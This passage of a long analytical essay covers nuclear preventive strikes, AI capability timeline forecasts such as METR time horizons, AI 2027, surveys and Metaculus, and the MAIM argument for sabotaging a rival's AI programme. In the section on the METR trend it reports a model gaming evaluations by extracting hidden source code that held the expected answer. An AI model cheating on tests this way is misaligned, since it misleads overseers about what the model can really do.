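This let governments disagree about the danger while accepting much the same technical facts, depending on whether they focused on Iran's current activity or its capability. In March 2025, the US director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon. In June, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that it could have one within a year, perhaps within months.

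Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a leaked early assessment that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

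His inspectors could also no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapon grade. The attacks damaged the equipment and cut off the information analysts needed to calculate breakout time. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again about eight months later, at the end of February 2026.

### What made a date usable

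Nuclear forecasts are based on physical steps that take a known minimum time. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which require large plants that aircraft and satellites can photograph. Once analysts know the size of a reactor, they can estimate how much plutonium it will produce in a year. When a country tests a bomb, everyone can see that the date has passed. For the Russian army programme of 1914, forecasters could instead use its budget, target size and completion year.

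Even so, this kind of evidence supports an earliest date much better than an expected one. In 1963, American analysts worked out how soon China could make a bomb using a reactor they believed they had found, but they still had to judge how many difficulties the Chinese would meet and whether there was a second reactor. In 1949, when Soviet plants were hidden from view, even the earliest date estimated for a Soviet bomb turned out to be too late. Photographs of a plant also can't show whether a government has decided to build a bomb, which was the main uncertainty about Iran.

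States have also acted early with very little evidence of a date. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Historical Trends on Preemption* calls the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, a "preemptive race" against supposed German efforts. The Allies sped up their own work and also used sabotage and bombing against Germany's. From 1942 they repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway that they considered the main bottleneck in Germany's programme, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water and equipment away from it. Towards the end of the war, American investigators found that Germany had been nowhere near a bomb.

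### What held leaders back

The most practical obstacle was doubt that an attack would work. American officials could not be sure they had found every Chinese plant, and the main test site was more than 1,000 miles from any potential base. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility whose destruction would delay the whole programme. Before the strikes on Iran, he listed six sites there that an attacker would probably need to destroy.

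Leaders also worried about what would follow a successful attack. Eisenhower said that occupying a defeated Soviet Union would be far beyond American resources. RAND finds that advocates of preventive war compared casualties now with casualties later, but had no answer to the problem of occupation and ignored the effect on America's alliances. European governments had good reason to object, since they would have been caught between the two sides.

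RAND considers moral objections the main obstacle to a preventive war against the Soviet Union. In a Gallup poll of September 1954, fewer than 14 per cent of Americans agreed that the United States should fight Russia while it still had the advantage in nuclear weapons, and 75 per cent disagreed. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, called the idea of provoking a war "abhorrent". Eisenhower was nevertheless prepared to launch a nuclear attack first if he learned that Soviet forces were about to move.

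Some leaders wanted a partner but could not find one. The United States never got Soviet support against China. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help against a South African nuclear plant, and Washington did not respond positively. India considered a joint attack with Israel on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved plans for a strike before calling it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation.

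### How often states have attacked early

Pre-emptive wars, in the strict sense, are very rare. According to a Carnegie Council article, *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), by the political scientist Dan Reiter, counts three in the past century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. The article explains that rivals can seldom tell whether the other side's preparations are aggressive or defensive. Preventive wars are common by comparison, at least if one accepts the reasons attackers give.

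That condition matters because almost any attacker can claim to fear the future. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* counts both kinds together among 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars. Its best estimate is that 29 per cent qualify, or about 23 wars, but the figure ranges from 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. The share is 15 to 18 per cent for wars up to 1900 and 30 to 39 per cent for wars after 1945.

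Attacks on nuclear programmes are a narrower and more useful comparison. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They then tested statistically which conditions made this more likely. They expected three to matter:

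- a history of violent conflict between the two states
- a highly autocratic government in the state with the nuclear programme
- foreign policy interests that diverge

The results supported them. For past violent conflict, the estimated coefficient was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the link. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the original data and reproduced the figures Fuhrmann and Kreps had reported. This confirms the calculation, but not that the list of cases was complete.

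None of the three conditions is a date. The United States had every reason to expect a British bomb in the early 1950s but did not consider attacking to delay it. Australia, Britain, France and India were democracies that built or thought about building nuclear weapons, but every state without nuclear weapons whose programme was attacked was non-democratic. States seem to treat a forecast as a reason to use force only when it concerns a country that is already an enemy.

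Surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps find that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deters attackers. This seems to conflict with India's restraint over Kahuta and with Fuhrmann's explanation that the likely military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea. Both could be true. The expected consequences may have little effect on which states consider an attack, since a government can study the option before it knows what would follow, but they may still stop many of those states from going ahead.

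Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted such facilities, most of them during wars already under way. With so few cases, a handful of missing ones could change the results.

### Attacks and threats that leave no trace

Some cases are probably missing, because governments hide plans they do not carry out. Until 1988, there was little public evidence that Kennedy had considered using force against China. The historian Gordon Chang documented it that year, and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security assistant, dismissed it as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson later used declassified papers to show that officials had drawn up contingency plans and that Bundy had played a central part in the effort.

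The official record can also be incomplete. The diary of Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, describes a White House meeting in June 1963 at which someone raised an "accidental drop" on China's nuclear facilities. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) shows that the government's published version of the entry omits the passage. When the record leaves out attacks that were considered but not carried out, governments that consider attacking look more likely to do it than they are.

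A count of attacks leaves out threats that succeeded, so it makes states look more restrained than they were. During the North Korean crisis of 1994, the US defence secretary, William Perry, was prepared to risk a war to stop the country's nuclear programme. The two sides instead reached a deal that held for some years. This looks like restraint because no attack took place, but the possibility of force may have helped produce the agreement. A government that never starts a nuclear programme because it fears an attack may not appear in the data at all.

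A successful attack can destroy the evidence needed to judge it. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor before it ran, and Syria bulldozed the remains, so nobody can say when the reactor would have produced material for a bomb or whether Syria would have built one.

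## How dangerous AI capability is dated, and why the dates disagree

In the nuclear cases, analysts could work from reactors, enrichment plants and the minimum time needed to make plutonium. AI forecasters have nothing comparable, so they extend trends in test results, model the research process, survey experts, run forecasting platforms, or rely on what companies say about their own plans. In late 2026, most of the prominent dates fell between 2027 and 2050. Much of that spread comes from forecasters dating different capabilities, but some reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

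### Extending a measured trend

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time the task takes skilled people. METR times skilled people on software tasks, including machine learning and cybersecurity, then has a model attempt each task six times. It fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 per cent chance of success.

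The term "time horizon" is easy to misread, because a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would, and cannot do many two-hour tasks at all. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

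*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a set of tasks that includes much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is a little slower than METR's January estimate but almost twice as fast as the original one.

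Other measures also show faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and checked which curve best predicted results not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

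The faster trend may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Companies have recently spent much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but they cannot keep raising its share of their computing budget once that share is large.

### From 16 hours to a working month

The forecast date for AI being able to do a task that takes a person a working month, or about 167 hours, depends on how fast its time horizon doubles. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings. Counted from May 2026, that is about 10 months (March 2027) if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 14 months (July 2027) if it doubles every four months, and 24 months (May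 2028) if it doubles every seven months.

November's figure points to a similar date, the middle of 2027. A working month is about two doublings from a 40-hour working week, or a little over seven months at the latest rate.

The starting figures are much less certain than this arithmetic suggests. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on its May task set, because the best models can do most of those tasks, leaving too few hard ones to show where they fail. The problem was already visible in February. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, which is more doublings than it takes to get from 16 hours to a working month.

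Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR can count such a run as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out, and it says the measured horizon depends heavily on how it detects and treats these attempts. A model that cheats in a test may still be dangerous, but its score is no longer a good guide to how long a task it can complete without cheating.

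Another objection, made by Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, is that METR's tasks are contrived. Witkin also argues that the people METR timed were too few and unrepresentative. METR partly accepts that the tasks are contrived. All the tasks in its original study could be marked automatically, and none involved working with anyone else.

### Scenarios and models of AI research

To turn a time horizon into a date for dangerous capability, someone has to decide which horizon matters and what happens after AI reaches it. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, did this in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A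 median here is the date that he thought the capability was equally likely to arrive before or after. Lifland also explains that they chose specific details to make the story concrete, even where any one detail was unlikely.

The group's dates have since moved both later and earlier. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. This is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the scenario's leap to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. By April 2026, however, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved earlier, to mid-2028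 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The group also changed how it estimates the progress that an automated coder would require. Its model had used METR's time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead write that this method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, or whether any would. They now prefer the speed-up that AI gives software engineers. They estimate how quickly the gain in speed doubles (if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5) and extend the trend to the level that an automated coder would provide.

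The biggest change came in November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. The forecasters inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening so soon at less than 4 per cent.

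Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They reach their dates in several ways:

- Keeping only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.
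- Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they draw heavily on figures from one company, so an error in those figures would shift several dates at once. The authors wrote the update quickly and warn that it may contain modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

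### Asking experts and forecasters

Surveys give much later dates. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The group's survey a year earlier had put that date 13 years later, at 2060.

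The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* puts the median date for AGI at 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on past questions. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts gave that an 80 per cent chance. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

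The dates are earlier on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make and revise forecasts. In late July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028, and about 1,900 expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. These forecasts predate METR's study of Anthropic. Unlike the survey respondents, Metaculus forecasters are self-selected, and many follow AI closely because they expect it to matter soon.

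### Company targets and single dangers

A company target is a plan as well as a prediction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards it. OpenAI can put more people and computing power into meeting the target, and will probably also be the one to announce that the target has been met.

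Some institutes instead measure one danger at a time. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well models can carry out cyber attacks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of the cyber tasks a model could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had found newer models ahead of that trend. A government that mainly fears cyber attacks could learn more from these measurements than from any date for AGI. The date of dangerous cyber capability might already have passed, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that one of its models had crossed the company's own highest threshold for cyber danger.

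### What the dates imply for the next year

A median date also implies an annual hazard. If the hazard, h, stays constant and the median is n years away, then

h = 1 − 0.5^(1/n)

The table applies this with December 2026 as the starting date. The threshold of about 17 per cent in the earlier illustration corresponds to a median about 3.8 years later, in autumn 2030.

| Source | Capability | Median | Annual hazard |
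|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that replaces all human AI researchers | 2027 | 50% or more |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | about 33% |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | about 11% |
| AI Impacts | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 | about 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 2050 | under 3% |

The dates therefore fall well to either side of the illustrative threshold. Much the same crowd answered both Metaculus questions, but the resulting dates fall on opposite sides. The last figure in the table is slightly too high because it leaves out the experts' 20 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including that chance lowers the hazard to about 2 per cent.

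Real forecasts rarely have a constant hazard. Someone who is confident that AGI will arrive in 2032, give or take a year, sees almost no danger in 2027 and a great deal in 2031. A leader who does not know whom to believe also faces a changing hazard. Suppose the leader gives equal weight to two forecasters, one who puts the annual hazard at one third and one who puts it at 3 per cent. The combined hazard for the first year is 18 per cent, just above the threshold. If nothing happens that year, the first forecaster becomes less credible and the hazard for the second year falls to about 15 per cent. Waiting exposes the leader to the risk, but it also provides evidence about which forecaster is right.

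### Different capabilities under similar names

The AI Impacts survey provides the clearest evidence that definitions matter. Its median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that wording affects the answers at least as much as views about technology do.

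The difference between the Metaculus questions is more sensible, because the later one also requires a system that can control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work but requires AI to beat a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive years before AI met either standard, and might be enough to alarm a rival.

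At the other extreme, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has suggested that people will eventually date AGI to about September 2026, when the company launched GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that outside researchers disagree. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, but only 62.7 per cent with the neutral software used to compare models. The test's organisers say that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

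### How reliable the AI has to be

METR's headline figures are for 50 per cent success. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that this is a low bar and that reliability is the main weakness of current AI. The Decoder reports, in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

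The gap widens further outside the test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on work by their own staff. At 80 per cent success, he finds a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He calculates that an estimate based on METR's chart would be 33 times too high for OpenAI.

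The next table shows how long it would take to reach a 167-hour task from each starting point. The first two rows use METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview, and the third uses Naam's figure for OpenAI.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 4 hours at 80% success | 5.4 | 16 months | 22 months | 38 months |
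| 16 minutes at 80% success, real work | 9.3 | 27 months | 37 months | 65 months |

Even the third row gives a date around 2029 or 2030 at the two faster rates. A low starting point delays the date by only a few years if growth stays exponential, so Naam's claim about growth is more damaging. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, none of the doubling times in the table applies, though four months is a short period for judging a trend.

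Part of the gap also comes from how METR measures time. The people it times are new to each task, and Naam notes that someone who already knows the work may be up to ten times faster. A factor of ten would account for more than three of the five doublings between METR's chart and OpenAI's figures.

The success rate that matters depends on the danger. An attacker who loses little by repeating a cyber attack may accept a 50 per cent success rate. A general who wants AI to help disarm a nuclear power would need near-certain success, but METR does not measure time horizons at 99 per cent reliability because doing so would require many more tasks.

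### Whether AI research speeds itself up

Forecasters who extend a trend usually assume that progress will continue at a steady rate. The AI Futures Project assumes that better AI will speed up the research that produces the next AI, which makes the final stages much shorter. A forecaster who accepts this assumption can start from the same measurements as a sceptic and reach a date years earlier.

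The argument depends largely on research taste, AI researchers' term for judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. If AI remains poor at this, people will continue to slow the process, however fast AI writes code. METR's November tests suggest that it is still poor. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR tested public models, while the AI Futures Project relies on evidence about what Anthropic's unreleased models do inside the company, so both findings could be correct.

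### Who is forecasting, and what they want

The companies know most about their own progress, but they also have the most to gain from what others believe about it. A near date can attract investors and staff, and support a call for regulation or for limits on a rival. Anthropic was preparing for its stock-market listing during METR's study and had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports co-founder Sam McCandlish's reply that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders still cannot check the estimate that was the main reason the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier.

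METR has ties to the companies as well. It takes no money from them, but The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR accepts free computing credits in exchange for helping test their models. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Futures Project has a different stake, since it wants companies to pause and an early date makes a pause more urgent.

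None of this shows that any particular date is wrong. Interests also don't explain some of the changes, such as the AI Futures Project's move in 2025 to later dates, which weakened its own case for urgency. Interests matter most when outsiders can't see the evidence.

### Whose date counts

The relevant date is the one the rival's leaders believe. The hazard is far below the illustrative threshold if China's leaders expect AGI around 2050, and far above it if they accept the latest AI Futures forecast. For Washington, the relevant date is when American leaders expect China to reach AGI.

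Evidence about what Beijing believes is thin and mostly indirect. In the CNAS report, Stokes uses four "lenses", or competing interpretations, to examine whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. He concludes that none is enough by itself and that China's approach is best understood as a messy, still-changing mixture of all four. He adds that AGI may or may not one day become the guiding aim of China's AI community.

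China's official dates are targets for using AI throughout the economy rather than forecasts of AI capability. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan that called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A government could pursue these targets whether or not it expected AGI. Some Chinese company leaders speak much as their American counterparts do. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. Nobody outside China's political leadership knows how much weight it gives to such statements.

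According to IAPS, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that building bigger language models, the technology behind today's leading systems, will lead to superintelligence. Oscar Delaney, who wrote the analysis, warns that if the doubters are wrong, China may be working on other designs when American superintelligence arrives and be taken by surprise. While these doubts last, they also give China less reason to attack. But a leader can doubt language models and still expect a different approach to produce superintelligence soon.

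Delaney nevertheless thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He bases this on how much he expects Chinese awareness to grow in the coming years, so his estimate is weak evidence of what Beijing thinks now. He also notes that China can learn by spying what American companies are building, but not how the technology will affect the balance of power.

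Beliefs about dates can change very quickly. Lifland had expected a superhuman AI researcher around 2030, but he moved his median to 2027 because of one report. In the illustration, that change raises the annual hazard from about the threshold to three times the threshold. If a government changed its mind as abruptly, its rival might keep relying on an outdated view of what that government believed.

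## Sabotage and military strikes against a rival's AI programme

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that a government that suddenly came to expect superintelligence within a year or two would threaten the AI programme of a rival that might get there first, and attack it if threats failed. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper came out.

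### The argument for MAIM

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither dares to start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI is approaching a similar condition, in which any state that openly tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke a crippling response, probably cyberattacks on its data centres and perhaps missile strikes.

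Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is only loosely comparable to mutual assured destruction (MAD). A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see has happened. Under MAIM, a state attacks because it expects its rival's research to succeed, so it has to rely on a forecast. It is also more likely to carry out its threat, because a cyberattack is far less destructive than a nuclear war.

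Oscar Delaney's analysis for IAPS restates the argument as three premises. He assumes that the United States leads and China responds, although the same logic would apply to other rivals:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China therefore attacks or sabotages American AI.
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

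If all three hold, the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. Besides making this prediction, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments preserve the standoff, because they think it is safer for both countries to advance slowly under threat of sabotage than for one to race ahead. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them. Delaney finds that critics have sometimes confused the prediction with the recommendation. A person could accept that China would sabotage American AI and still think the United States should do everything possible to prevent the sabotage.

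### Would China expect to lose its power?

The main reason for the first premise is that a small lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research. The leading state could use its advantage to hold back its rivals' AI, then build up its economy and finally its armed forces. Delaney does not think reaching superintelligence a week early would be enough, because the outcome depends on the gap between the two countries' AI. If China's AI always stayed nearly as good as the leader's, China would probably keep its power.

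China could also fear an American superintelligence that the Americans cannot control. This fear does not depend on American intentions, so no promise of good behaviour would remove it. If American leaders share this fear, they also have a reason to slow down.

The main reason for doubt is China's nuclear arsenal. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every weapon, and that dozens of surviving warheads might be enough to deter the United States. Even so, he puts this premise at 70 per cent (see previous section).

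### Would China attack?

Delaney counts the second premise as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months. The possible attacks range from hacking to nuclear strikes, and he thinks each more severe option is much less likely than the one before.

China's best reason to attack is the commitment problem. Before the United States has a decisive advantage, it can do little that would still bind it afterwards, when international pressure would no longer work. As a partial solution, Delaney considers whether the United States could require its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a new AI without this safeguard. But American leaders may not want to restrict themselves so much.

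Even a dominant United States might leave China alone, because a confrontation would use up resources and end profitable trade, and a few surviving Chinese warheads could still threaten American cities. But China would then depend on American restraint, which few governments would accept if they could avoid it.

Fear of escalation is the strongest reason for China not to attack American AI data centres. The data centres also support the wider economy and the armed forces, so Washington might mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger one. China might also see no need to attack if it thinks it can keep up by copying or stealing American models, though even with the same models it might fall behind because it has fewer chips to run them on.

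China would also have no obvious moment to act. The United States could add computing power and train slightly larger models month after month, without taking a step big enough to provoke an attack. Delaney replies that vague threats can deter too. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down an aircraft, but the possibility makes it more cautious. Airspace has borders, though, so both sides know roughly where the danger begins. AI development has no comparable boundary, and China might not be able to tell how far an American project had progressed.

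The value of a six-month delay depends on what the attacker does with the time. If China is only two to three months behind, as The Cipher Brief claims, and its developers keep working at the same pace, a six-month delay to the American programme would put China ahead. This makes sabotage more attractive, but it also gives the United States a reason to respond in kind.

Delaney gives the second premise a probability of about 60 per cent if the first is true. He thinks the strategic case for attacking is strong, but that Chinese leaders and institutions might find it hard to start an attack.

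### Would the United States back down?

American voters do not seem to care much about dominating the world with AI, but they would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. A settlement that left both countries intact would meet most American goals. China might also agree to limit its own AI in return, because if it fears superintelligence enough to attack, it may be willing to slow down.

But American leaders might see a settlement as weakness, or think that China is bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that it followed with little action. The United States might also keep going despite the attacks, by moving its work underground or spreading it over many sites. That would take time and money, and China could catch up in the meantime. China could also claim to have tampered with American models. Even a false claim might stop the American military from trusting its own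 AI.

Delaney puts this premise at about 60 per cent too. Multiplying his three figures gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three premises hold.

His figures also imply a 42 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6) that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months. He gives the United States a 40 per cent chance of not backing down after that, so the chance of a serious attack followed by American defiance is about 17 per cent. These cases are the most likely to lead to war, though not all of them would.

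These are one analyst's judgements, and small changes in them matter. Halving the first figure would halve all the results. Delaney acknowledges that the premises are also linked, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce American resistance.

The definition behind the 25 per cent figure also leaves out the best outcome that supporters of MAIM hope for. If the threat of sabotage alone persuaded the United States to slow down, China would never need to attack, and the second premise would be false even though deterrence had worked.

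### Whether governments should want this standoff

Delaney compares three outcomes. In one, sabotage leads to a nuclear war. In another, it leads to a negotiated slowdown, which gives researchers more time to make AI safe. In the third, China does not interfere and the United States races to superintelligence alone. Which is preferable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve the safety problem without extra time, and how much someone minds sharing the future with China.

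The disagreement affects decisions now. Someone who wants the standoff would put data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid the strictest computer security, so that China could see what was happening and have an alternative to missiles. Someone who wants the United States to race would harden its data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Delaney thinks both should support research on how to verify an agreement, because either might need one later.

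*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing, but warns that the standoff would become very unstable if companies protected their projects so well against hacking and other sabotage that only the threat of missile strikes remained. On this view, better security could make a crisis worse, which is a reason to leave AI projects somewhat exposed.

Good security would still have benefits. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to become more resilient however fast AI advances. A rival that could not hack a data centre might also give up, because missile strikes on a nuclear power are much harder to contemplate than a cyberattack. The danger of escalation is greatest if the rival thinks its survival is at stake, because then it might use whatever options it has left.

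Deterrence is also unlikely to last forever. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that it will slow AI development rather than halt it permanently. Supporters of MAIM would need to use the extra time to reach an agreement or make AI safer. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war altogether and favours mutual restraint and reassurance.

### Attacking to keep a monopoly

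Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are mainly concerned with a state that is falling behind. Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war over AGI unlikely, but see more danger from a state that already has a monopoly than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. Another version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, which may not lead to war.

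They analyse the danger using four variables, which Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, lists:

- the kind of power shift that leaders expect
- how well the available preventive actions would work
- what those actions would cost
- how inevitable leaders think a conflict with the rival is

The risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. MAIM's first premise rests largely on these beliefs.

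The variables fit the earlier suggestion that a state with AGI might expect to win easily. Such a state would also have seen what AGI can do, whereas a state trying to prevent an AGI monopoly has to risk war on the basis of a forecast.

The first state to build AGI might not use its monopoly to attack a rival. If the second state is only a few months behind, the monopoly could end before the first is ready to attack. The American nuclear monopoly, the closest historical case, ended without an attack on the Soviet Union. But the American arsenal was small, and a state with AGI might not face that limit.

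If Burdette and Demelash are right, the danger would continue after AGI arrives and could be greater just after a forecast date than before it. An American lead would make the United States the more likely attacker. This creates what Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, calls a trap for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI could become might help them prepare, but it might also create the beliefs that make an attack more likely. Clark's own company publishes forecasts of this kind.

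### Fearon's reply: a nuclear power can afford to come second

James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why power shifts can lead to war, does not think AGI will cause a shift large enough to justify a war. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with nuclear weapons would remain very hard to conquer or coerce even if its rival reached AGI first.

Fearon's argument starts with nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so a state's safety depended largely on its size and wealth. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not been able to make it give them up. Fearon argues that an AGI that made the United States enormously rich would likewise not enable it to invade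 China.

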